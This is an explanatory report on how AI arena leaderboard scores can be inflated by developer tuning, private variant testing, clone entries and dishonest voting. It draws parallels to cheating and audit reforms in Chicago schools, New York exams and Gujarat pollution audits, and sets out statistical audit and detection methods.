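Old prompts are useful because people submit some of them again. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, an average of 20% each month were duplicates or near-duplicates, peaking at 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including near-duplicates.

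Suppose 9% of next month's battles use prompts that a developer has already seen, and training on them raises its model's win rate on those prompts from 50% to 60%. The overall win rate rises to 50.9%, which adds about 6 arena points. That moves the model up only two places near the top of the table, so memorised prompts alone can't produce a gain like Maverick's. Training for the kinds of question that users ask probably adds more.

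Arena prompts are also a narrow sample of what people might need from a model. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded most work on long documents. A developer that neglected long documents to improve its answers to puzzles would be like a teacher who drops untested topics.

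### Why older benchmarks kept their rankings

Experience with older AI benchmarks is more reassuring. By 2019 researchers had spent about a decade trying to raise scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and many suspected that their models had become fitted to its test images. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images by the original method and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14%, but the models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and by a larger margin. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old ones had been used repeatedly.

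The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Competitors could see their rank on one part of the data throughout a competition, but the final ranking used a part they had not been tested on before. The two rankings usually agreed well, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

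These results are good evidence that heavy reuse of a test doesn't always ruin its ranking. But the new photographs were of the same kind as the old ones, and their labels were mostly factual. Repeating an arena with new prompts from the same users would similarly detect luck and memorised prompts, but detecting tuning for voters would require a different kind of voter or prompt.

Two different tests can disagree because their content differs, and this problem arises again in *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026). *SSP-Bench* compared the ranking of models on nine existing safety tests with their ranking on newly generated prompts. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.016. This might suggest that developers had trained their models to pass the old tests.

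But the new prompts tested only whether models refused harmful requests, while two of the nine old tests measured whether a model's text contained harmful language. Without those two, tau rose to 0.670, so most of the apparent failure came from averaging two different abilities together.

### An audit for arena scores

No published study appears to have fully audited arena scores, so this design and its figures are illustrative. For each developer, a researcher would measure how many points a newer model gained over an older one on the arena, then measure the gain between the same two models in a separate set of comparisons. If the arena gain were much larger, the difference might be inflation.

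Changing the prompts and the voters separately would help to find the cause:

| Prompts | Voters | Likely cause if the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| New, but of the kind arena users write | Arena users | Luck or memorised prompts |
| New, but of the kind arena users write | People who don't use arenas | Tuning for arena users' tastes |
| From other work, such as long documents | Arena users | Training that concentrated on arena topics |

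Ordinary voters may all tend to favor confident, well-formatted answers even when they are wrong, so experts would also have to check whether the answers were correct. Programmers could run the code, and lawyers could look up the cases. If experts checked 500 answers from each model and found serious errors in about 10%, the standard error of the difference in error rates would be 1.9 percentage points, so only a difference of about 4 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance. A newer model that gained 60 arena points without making fewer errors might be easier to read, but the gain would not be evidence that it was more reliable.

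Both sets of comparisons should include the same older models, so that the scores can be put on a common scale. The models' scores spread further apart when voters agree with each other more, even if the models have not changed. Education researchers account for differences in scale by expressing gains in standard deviations, and an arena researcher could divide each gain by the spread of the older models' scores.

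An arena audit that starts now could measure inflation from earlier years, because old open-weight models can still be run on new prompts. A school system can't go back and give a new test to the fourth graders of 1994. The audit could also detect tuning that every developer does to the same extent, which can't be seen in the residuals from a prediction model. If new models from all developers beat the old ones by 30 points more on the arena than in the audit, all the scores at the top of the leaderboard may be inflated.

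The next table shows the chance of detecting 30 points of inflation in one developer's newer model, assuming 20,000 arena votes for each model and a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column also allows for innocent differences between the two sets of comparisons, such as an unusual strength in fiction, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Audit votes for each model | Power if both measure exactly the same thing | Power with innocent differences |
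|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 93% | 52% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 58% |

Beyond 3,000 votes, better prompts would help more than extra votes, which can't remove the innocent differences. The researcher could reduce these differences by comparing developers. If most developers' gains shrink by about 15 points in the audit and one developer's shrinks by 50, a general difference in content can't explain the extra 35 points. Several pairs of models from the same developer would strengthen the case, because a strength in fiction might explain one large difference but is less likely to explain a large difference at every release.

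Arena could also follow Koretz and Béguin and hide the audit in its ordinary traffic. It could mix in prompts from lawyers, nurses or engineers and send the answers to experts as well as to regular voters. A developer could not then enter one version of its model for the audit and another for the votes. But the developer's API would record the audit prompts, and the developer could train on them, so Arena would have to commission new prompts for each round.

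## Cheating in Chicago classrooms: evidence in the individual answers

An audit of arena scores would need new prompts and new voters. For other tests, investigators can sometimes find evidence of cheating in the original results, if someone kept each person's answer to each question. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt (2003) used such records to look for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had cheated on their pupils' behalf, for instance by changing wrong answers on their answer sheets.

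The data included every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test, between 1993 and 2000. There were more than 700,000 annual pupil records from about 40,000 classes, with one reading test and three mathematics tests each year. The data also included the pupils' scores from the years before and after.

### Two signs of cheating

One sign of cheating is a sharp gain that doesn't last. Pupils keep much of what a good teacher taught them, but a corrected answer sheet doesn't help them the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year. They did the same for the gain those pupils made a year later, then calculated

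SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class with ranks of 0.95 and 0.10 gets 1.71, while a class in the middle both times gets 0.50.

The other sign is a set of answers that pupils were unlikely to give on their own. Jacob and Levitt measured this in four ways. They looked for the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions, because the quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same few questions on many sheets. They measured how similar a class's answers were over the whole test, and whether the similarity was concentrated in certain questions. They also checked whether pupils missed more easy questions and got more hard ones right than other pupils with the same total score.

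Each sign can have an innocent cause. An excellent teacher can produce a large gain, and a class that spent months on fractions may give similar answers. But in honest classes the two signs are almost unrelated. If they were completely unrelated, 0.25% of classes would be in the top 5% on both, but more than 1% were.

To estimate how many classes had cheated, Jacob and Levitt first looked at classes with only moderately suspicious answers, where they expected little cheating. Among these classes, unusual score swings became only slightly more common as answers became more suspicious. They extended that trend to the most suspicious classes and attributed the unusual swings beyond the number it predicted to cheating.

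### How unlikely a shared string of answers can be

Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each possible answer, based on the pupil's background and scores in other years. To judge a block of answers, they multiplied these probabilities across the questions in the block, then across the pupils who gave the same answers.

Suppose six pupils in a class of 20 all get the same five consecutive questions right. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

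| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pupil gets one question right | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that a pupil gets all five right | 59% | 0.24% |
| Expected number of such pupils in the class | 11.8 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least six such pupils | Over 99% | 8 in a trillion |

A 40-question test has 36 blocks of five consecutive questions, so a researcher who searches them all has 36 chances to find a coincidence. Even if every question were hard, the chance of finding one anywhere on the test would be only about 3 in 10 billion.

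The class's total score would give almost no evidence of cheating. If a teacher had filled in those 30 hard answers correctly, the pupils would have got about nine right anyway, so the average for a class of 20 would rise by about one question. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of seven questions, that average varies by about 1.6 questions through chance alone.

These probabilities assume that pupils answer independently, which isn't quite true of pupils who share a teacher. Jacob and Levitt therefore used the probabilities only to rank classes.

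### How much cheating they found

Depending on the cutoffs, Jacob and Levitt estimated that 1.1% to 2.1% of classes had cheated on any given test, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests in a year. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating.

The true figures are probably higher, because the method misses moderate cheating. Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets and counted how often they could detect the change:

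| Answers corrected | Detected if the questions were consecutive | Detected if they were scattered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 answers for a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% |
| 6 answers for half the class | 50–60% | 34% |

Many of these classes would otherwise have had small gains, so even with the extra marks their scores did not look unusual. False alarms were rare. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a good teacher who helped half the class answer six more questions correctly, the method wrongly flagged the class 2% of the time.

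Cheating also responded to incentives. Chicago's 1996 reforms put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and held back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In classes one standard deviation below average, one of these policies raised the rate of suspected cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Stronger classes showed no significant change. Signs of cheating were also 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would need two sets of correct answers to cheat.

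### The retests

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for retesting. They describe the results in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely.

The classes included two comparison groups, one with large gains but no suspicious answers and one chosen at random. The next table shows average gains since the previous year, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

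| Classes | Reading gain | Change on retest | Mathematics gain | Change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random classes, both subjects combined | 14.5 | −2.3 | | |

The mathematics results show why individual answers are stronger evidence than totals. Two groups had almost the same gain, 30.0 and 28.8 points, so totals alone could not distinguish them. Their individual answers predicted which group would lose a third of its gain on the retest and which would keep nearly all of it. Pupils may have tried less hard on a retest that didn't count, but that would have lowered the comparison groups' scores too.

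Some of the suspected classes had also learned a lot. Those with large gains in mathematics kept 19.3 points of those gains, more than the city's average of 16.9. The economists had to select classes partly for large gains because the following year's scores did not exist yet, and this made them more likely to pick classes whose gains were real.

Of the four measures of suspicious answers, the one that best predicted a fall in scores on retesting was for missing easy questions and getting hard ones right. The method probably missed some cheats. School officials retested four classes because of anonymous tips, and their reading scores fell by an average of 6.8 points, although the economists had not found any of them suspicious enough to select. The school system investigated 29 classes and later began disciplinary action against several staff.

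### The individual records on an arena

An arena score is a total too, and tuning, luck and dishonest voting can all raise it by the same amount. The records behind it can help to separate them:

| Record | Pattern to look for | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | One person picks a model far more often than other voters do | Dishonest voting, or unusual taste |
| Prompts | Many similar prompts suddenly appear, for example in one language | Someone choosing prompts that suit a model, or a new group of users |
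| Answers | The arena entry answers differently from the public model | A special arena version, or different settings |

As in Chicago, each pattern has an innocent explanation, so it is stronger evidence when it appears with another sign, such as a score that falls after launch.

### Testing one voter's record

The Bradley-Terry fit gives a probability for every vote, so a researcher can compare a voter's choices with what typical voters would have chosen. Suppose a voter took part in several battles involving model A. If *p* is A's predicted chance of winning each battle and *W* is the number of times the voter chose A, then

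z = (W − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

If A had an even chance in each of 40 battles, a typical voter would choose it about 20 times. A voter who chose it 32 times would be 3.8 standard deviations above that (z = 3.8). A typical voter would choose A 32 or more times in only about one of every 11,000 sets of 40 battles.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, propose a similar test that uses a voter's whole record. They calculate how probable the record would be for an ordinary voter, simulate many ordinary voters, and flag the record if it is less probable than 99% of the simulated ones. In their experiments, the test detected careless attackers but not those who imitated ordinary voters. They suggest publishing slightly randomised scores, so that anyone who copies the published ranking departs from real voters' preferences,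 but the randomisation makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

The test assumes that honest voters have similar preferences. Suppose some honest voters prefer short answers and choose a terse model 65% of the time, although the fit predicts 50%. The next table compares them with dishonest voters who choose the model 90% of the time, with the test set to flag at most 1% of typical voters.

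| Battles involving the model | Honest voters with minority taste flagged | Dishonest voters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 96% |
| 50 | 39% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 70% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 98% | Over 99% |

With more votes per person, the test flags more honest voters who have a minority taste, because they really do differ from the average. Suppose 10,000 people have each voted in 100 such battles, and 500 of them prefer short answers while 20 are dishonest. The test would flag about 430 people, only 20 of them dishonest. If Arena deleted the votes of everyone flagged, the ranking would also lose most of the votes from people who like short answers.

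A better test would account for each voter's tastes. Someone who likes short answers will choose them from any model, so the researcher could include that preference when predicting the person's votes. A dishonest voter would still favour one model when its answer was long, or even when it had plainly failed to answer the question. Such votes resemble the Chicago pupils' mistakes on easy questions, because honest behaviour rarely produces either.

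### How much dishonest votes can change

Huang and colleagues simulated dishonest voting on a log of about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a top-five model up one place took between 322 and 1,236 dishonest votes. Moving a low-ranked model a few places took about 30% as many dishonest votes as moving a high-ranked one, because the low-ranked models had fewer real votes.

Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and 42% of models could rise by more than ten. They found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset, so a large arena is harder to manipulate but not immune.

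New models' scores are easier to move. If a model has won half of its 3,000 battles, another 100 dishonest wins raise its win rate to 51.6% and its score by about 11 points, which is nearly four places near the top of the leaderboard.

Researchers have proposed that Arena require people to log in, limit how many votes each account casts, and block automated voting. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, report that Arena compared each user's votes with historical patterns, but that its automated-traffic checks failed to stop a test of 100 queries in October 2024. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a flood of prompts on one subject can't dominate the score. They also tried giving more weight to wins by strong models, which reduced the largest gain from entering clones from 15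 places to 8 but slightly increased the average gain.

There is less evidence that anyone has done this on a large scale. Arena told Huang and colleagues in early 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

All of this work is about dishonest voting. When developers tune a model for the leaderboard, the votes are still sincere, so a test of voters' records won't detect the tuning.

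### Testing whether two sets of answers come from one model

The most useful item-level test for tuning is to send the same prompts to the arena entry and the public model, then check whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. The test can't require exact matches, because a model usually words its answer differently each time.

Length alone would be enough to detect tuning as heavy as Llama 4 Maverick's. If the arena and released versions were identical, either would be equally likely to give the longer answer, and the chance that the arena version's answer would be longer on at least 19 of 20 prompts would be about 2 in 100,000.

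More subtle differences need a more general test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for customers who use a model through an endpoint, the address where a company serves it to other software. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token, then calculate

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

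where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers from the arena entry match each other at 30% of positions, those from the public model match at 32%, and answers from different sources match at only 22%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 0.44, or 0.18. For identical models it would be about zero. To find out whether chance could explain the distance, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate it.

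With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compressed or watermarked models. It also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. Tuning for arena voters would therefore probably cause detectable changes in a model's answers to prompts unrelated to the arena.

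Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 answered differently from the model Meta had released. Each test cost less than $1.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use simpler questions, such as asking a model to pick a number or a colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often. If one picks "7" in 30 of 50 attempts and another in 12 of 50, a standard chi-squared test shows that identical models would differ by at least this much only about once in 4,000 comparisons. The full test asks five such questions 50 times each. The researchers tried it on 240 pairings of 16 models, and for the four models they examined in detail, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

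### Harder cases

A developer could send only some arena users to a special version. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, studied the commercial equivalent, in which a provider secretly answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. They use a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it, then count the very surprising ones. The table gives the power of their test when another model answers 10% of requests:

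| Substitute | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 16 combinations of models and settings | 99% | Over 99% |
| Previous release of the same model, short answers | 33–42% | 62–71% |
| Previous release, long answers, one provider | 69% | 93% |
| Previous release, long answers, another provider | 0% | 0% |

Honest providers may also serve the same model with a different temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or add standing instructions. Mei and colleagues set their threshold high enough to tolerate a range of these differences, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 7% at each of 26 ordinary endpoints. With the same tolerance, their adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect a 10% substitution. A researcher testing an arena entry should therefore use the same settings for both versions wherever possible.

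A developer who recognises the test could also answer it with the public model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of evasion in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Repeated requests for a random colour would be easy to spot, so ordinary arena prompts are safer. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test that works with such prompts in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the endpoint and ranks it among many answers from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

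### Who could run the test on an arena

Arena could do this easily because it already sends prompts to every entry, and a few hundred extra requests per model would cost little. With hundreds of models to test, a 5% false-alarm rate would be too high, so Arena should use a stricter cutoff or retest any model it flags. It could also repeat the test after launch in case a developer changes the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method that costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that needs only the endpoint's text.

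Outsiders can select many ranked models by name on the site and collect their answers, but they have to trust that the same version takes part in anonymous battles. They would have to wait for a codenamed model to appear in a battle. If it took part in one battle in 50, collecting 250 answers would take about 12,500 battles, or 83 days at the rate of 150 a day that Singh and colleagues managed.

### What the test cannot detect

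Miao and colleagues point out that when their test finds a difference in answers, it can't distinguish a different model from the same model with hidden instructions or extra tools. This limitation matters less on an arena, because in either case people would be voting on something customers don't get. But the answers could also differ because the temperature was set differently, which could be an honest mistake.

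The test also doesn't measure how much the difference affected the votes. Compressing a model changes its answers, but voters might not notice. Arena could measure the effect by entering both versions and letting people vote between them. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of the rating gap would be about 11 points, small enough to detect a gain like Maverick's but not one of 10 points.

Finding no difference is weak evidence if the two versions are very similar, as the figures for previous releases show. It also can't rule out tuning for voters, since the developer may have released the tuned version.

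## Changing who does the scoring: New York exams, Gujarat pollution audits and arena rules

A rule change can sometimes reveal manipulation that comparing answers would miss. If people have been manipulating a score and a reform makes that harder, the suspicious pattern in the scores should shrink soon afterwards. Researchers have seen this with school exams in New York and pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In both places, the people reporting results had reasons to be lenient, and the reforms changed who did the scoring or who paid for it.

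### Exam marks that piled up at 65

High school students in New York have to pass the state's Regents exams to graduate. The exams are marked from 0 to 100, and the most important pass mark is 65. For many years, teachers at each student's own school marked the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history, according to Andrews (2016).

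A threshold test would detect this jump. Dee and colleagues also used a method called a bunching estimate to work out how many marks teachers had raised. They first identified which marks a teacher could have changed. They set the lower limit at 60 because schools had to re-mark mathematics and science exams that scored 60 to 64. In those subjects a teacher could usually add just enough partial credit to reach 65. In English, one more point on an essay typically added four to the final mark, so an exam could go from 63 to 67. The upper limit for English was therefore a few marks higher than for mathematics and science.

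They then fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each mark, leaving out the marks that teachers could have changed. The curve estimates how many exams would have received those marks without manipulation. An example with invented numbers shows the next step:

| Mark | Exams expected from the curve | Actual exams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 64 | 500 | 260 | −240 |
| 65 | 100 | 340 | +240 |

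If teachers moved exams from below the pass mark to above it, the shortfall below should equal the excess above. In the real data the two were close, and Dee and colleagues averaged them. In this example the average is 240 exams, or 40% of the 600 expected in the range. For the real exams, they estimated that teachers raised 43.9% of the marks in the range, or about 6% of all marks in the core subjects.

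If re-marking had only corrected honest mistakes, it would have lowered some marks as well as raised others. In mathematics and science, however, almost all the missing exams reappeared at exactly the pass mark. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important cutoffs, but the state marked those centrally, and the scores showed no jump at the cutoffs.

Dee and colleagues think that teachers raised marks mainly to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Teachers raised an estimated 60% of the marks in the range in 2001 and 2002, before new federal and city systems judged schools by their results, and 42% in 2008 to 2010. In a randomised experiment, schools whose staff could earn bonuses for better results raised 41% of these marks, compared with 44% at other schools. If Dee and colleagues are right, removing the bonuses and school ratings would have done little to stop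 the practice.

### What happened when schools stopped marking their own students

In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times reported the pattern. That May the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams that had just missed the pass mark. It later decided that teachers could no longer mark their own students' exams from January 2013. New York City tried this early, and in June 2012 it moved the marking of some exams from 164 of 330 high schools to central sites. The table gives the estimated share of marks in the range around 65 that teachers raised:

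| Exam date | Rule on re-marking | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| June 2011 | Banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| June 2012 | Banned | 0.4% (central marking) | 12.3% |

The ban came first, and manipulation fell by nearly 80%. Because the ban applied to everyone at once, the drop could in principle have had another cause, such as the newspaper stories. The trial of central marking provides a better comparison, because an unusual exam or a change in public attention would have affected both the trial schools and the others. Between 2011 and 2012 the rate fell by 16.8 percentage points in the trial schools and by 0.7 points in the others, so central marking probably accounts for about 16 points. The city did not choose the trial schools at random, but their students' earlier results were similar to those elsewhere.

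By June 2013 every school had central marking, and the manipulation appeared to be gone. Dee and colleagues can't say whether central marking alone would have been enough, because every school that adopted it was already under the earlier ban.

The reforms also made it possible to estimate how the extra marks had affected students. A raised mark increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, probably because some students moved on without understanding the basic material.

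### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was 24,000 rupees. That is less than it would usually cost to take the measurements and have a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

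Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it and left the rest under the old system. They assigned auditors to the chosen plants at random and paid each a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

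Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for airborne particles were striking:

| Readings for airborne particles | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, just below the legal limit | 73% | 19% |
| Old system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

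"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The auditors' reports alone would have shown a suspicious cluster in that range, but the independent checks were needed to rule out the honest explanation that plants were cleaning up only as much as the law required.

Across all the pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the checks. The new system cut this excess by about 80%. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement didn't come from using more honest firms.

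About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Limiting the influence of a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system lowers the 0.21 estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Spot checks, for example, would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, since auditors known to be lenient would get more work. Reported pollution fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which is some evidence that those payments helped.

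### Arena's rule changes as experiments

An arena's rule changes could provide similar evidence. If developers had been gaining from something that a new rule prevents, their scores should change when the rule takes effect. According to its policy, Arena has kept a dated log of changes to its methods since July 2025, so researchers can date many of them.

| Date | Change | Main difficulty for a before-and-after test |
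|---|---|---|
| 2025 | New website design | May have changed who voted and how |
| November 2025 | A separate rank for every model, with a rank spread | Affects ranks but not scores |
| By 30 April 2026 | Written confirmation that the arena and released versions are identical | Start date unclear, and no exempt group |
| May 2026 | Votes from ordinary chats count | Changed the mix of prompts |
| 26 October 2026 | Image battles in "agent mode" count toward the image ranking | Changed the kind of task |
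| 18 November 2026 | New set of indexes for AI agents | Changed what the scores measure |

The source for the image change is Arena's changelog, and the source for the agent change is Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which copies Arena's announcements. LMArena announced the new design alongside an earlier funding round.

Most of these changes affect how Arena calculates or displays its results. For these, Arena could calculate scores from the same votes under the old and new rules instead of comparing different months, and any difference would come from the rule change. Outsiders can't do this for recent changes because the public vote logs are too old.

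The identical-model rule offers the most promising test of developers' behaviour. If some developers had been entering special versions, as Meta did with Maverick, large gaps between the scores of the arena and public versions should have become rarer after the rule took effect. If each version has 3,000 votes, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points, so chance alone would put the arena version at least 30 points ahead in only about one model in 2,400. With 40 models launched before the rule and 40 after, five gaps that large before and none after would be statistically significant, but four before and none after would not. A researcher would need to find out when the rule began, for example from old copies of the policy, and get separate scores for the public versions.

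Another weakness of the rule as an experiment is that it applies to every developer, so there is no comparison group. In New York, the schools that still marked their own exams showed what would have happened without central marking. Arena could create a similar group by introducing its next rule in stages, for instance by randomly choosing half the developers to start three months early. Developers might object to the temporary difference in treatment, but Arena would learn whether the rule had worked.

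### Publishing the losing variants, or limiting their number

Singh and colleagues proposed two rules for private testing, a ban on withdrawing low scores and a limit on the number of variants. These rules would have different effects.

The ban would make every variant's score public, so anyone could correct the winner's score for luck. Developers could avoid this by testing variants elsewhere, with their own paid testers, and entering only the winner. Even then, luck in the testers' votes wouldn't carry over to the arena score, which would come from new votes on a single entry. But developers could still choose the variant with the most pleasing style, and the arena's disclosures wouldn't reveal the variants they rejected.

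A limit would also reduce luck, but it would have a larger effect on the real gain from choosing the variant that voters prefer. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with 3,000 votes per variant and true scores that have a standard deviation of 20 points:

| Variants allowed | Real gain in arena points | Gain from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 16.1 | 1.6 |

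Cutting the number of variants from 27 to three would remove only about 2 points of luck but about 22 points of real gain. The more of that real gain comes only from matching voters' taste in presentation, the stronger the case for the limit. A limit would also make access more equal, since a small company may have only three variants to test.

Hays and colleagues view private testing more favourably. They see it as a way for developers to learn which of their own models is best, as long as Arena counts only votes cast after a model's release. Their proposed ranking method uses what developers learn this way.

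### How a second copy raises a model's rank

Even with fresh votes, a developer can publicly enter several identical or nearly identical copies of a model, called clones, under different names. Each clone collects its own votes, so one will probably score higher than the others by luck, and the developer can advertise the best rank.

Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. In their simplest example, every developer has one equally good model. With ten developers, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies of its model, it has 5 of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%.

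A clone's battles with the other models also change all the fitted scores slightly, which could help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that the lottery-ticket effect is larger than this one when there are enough models and votes, provided the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of topping a ranking its developer cares about.

They also simulated clones using Arena's rankings from 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true strengths and generated new votes from them, so the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions held exactly. Even then, a single clone raised some models seven or more places. The gains were largest in smaller rankings such as coding and expert prompts, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models. They were much smaller in the main text ranking, and the best models gained almost nothing in any ranking. Clones therefore seem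 more useful for moving a model up a specialist ranking than for taking first place overall.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

Arena could look for clones by comparing models' answers, but a developer could evade this by making small changes to each copy. Hays and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require Arena to know which entries are clones. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models. Arena calculates scores from the votes as usual, then replaces each model's score with the minimum of that score and the scores of all the models its developer ranked higher.

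Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,450, and names copy A as the better one. By chance, one copy scores 1,456 and the other 1,444.

| Score of copy A | Score of copy B | Best score now | Best corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,456 | 1,444 | 1,456 | 1,456 |
| 1,444 | 1,456 | 1,456 | 1,444 |
| Average | | 1,456 | 1,450 |

Under the current method, the developer gets the luckier score both times. With the correction, its best score is always copy A's, so copy B has no effect. The developer can't benefit from luck because it had to choose a favourite before seeing the votes.

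Taking the minimum is important because averaging would let the developer keep half the benefit of the clone. The machine learning conference ICML has tried a related method in which authors rank their own papers, and when an author's ranking conflicts with the reviewers' scores, the method in effect averages those scores. On an arena, averaging would give both copies 1,450 in the second case, and the developer's best score would then average 1,453.

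### How strong the guarantee is

The correction doesn't stop a new competitor from changing everyone else's scores, so a clone can still help a little. Hays and colleagues measure a developer's success from 0 to 1. For a developer that cares about only one ranking, this is its chance of coming first in that ranking. They state that a developer can raise this measure by at most an amount of order 1/√s by entering anything other than one copy of each distinct model, where s is the number of votes for each pair of models.

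"Of order" means that an unknown constant multiplies 1/√s, so the formula shows how fast the possible gain shrinks but not how large it is. With 25 votes per pair, 1/√s is 0.2, and with 100 it is 0.1, so four times as many votes would halve the limit. The proof also contains a term of order 1/√m, where m is the number of models. More votes don't shrink that term, so the guarantee is strong only for an arena with many models as well as many votes.

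The simulations are more reassuring because, with the correction, the average gain from clones was close to zero in every ranking. A few models near the middle still rose by up to about two places.

### When developers rank their models wrongly

If developers rank their models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in the scores. In the simulations it also brought the overall ranking closer to the true order. But if a developer wrongly places a model with a true score of 1,450 above one with 1,500, the better model's score will fall to about 1,450, and collecting more votes won't fix it.

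Hays and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the developers' rankings. The correction improved accuracy until the number of pairs in the wrong order roughly equaled the number of models. That limit is low. A list of 300 models contains 44,850 pairs, and if 300 of them are in the wrong order, each model is in the wrong order relative to only two others on average. If the models' scores were spread evenly over 400 points, errors of about 2.4 points in the estimated strengths would cause this many mistakes. Few developers could predict an arena score that precisely without private testing.

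One variant of the method deals with such mistakes by using the developer's ranking only when two models' confidence intervals overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate the models, it ranks them by the votes.

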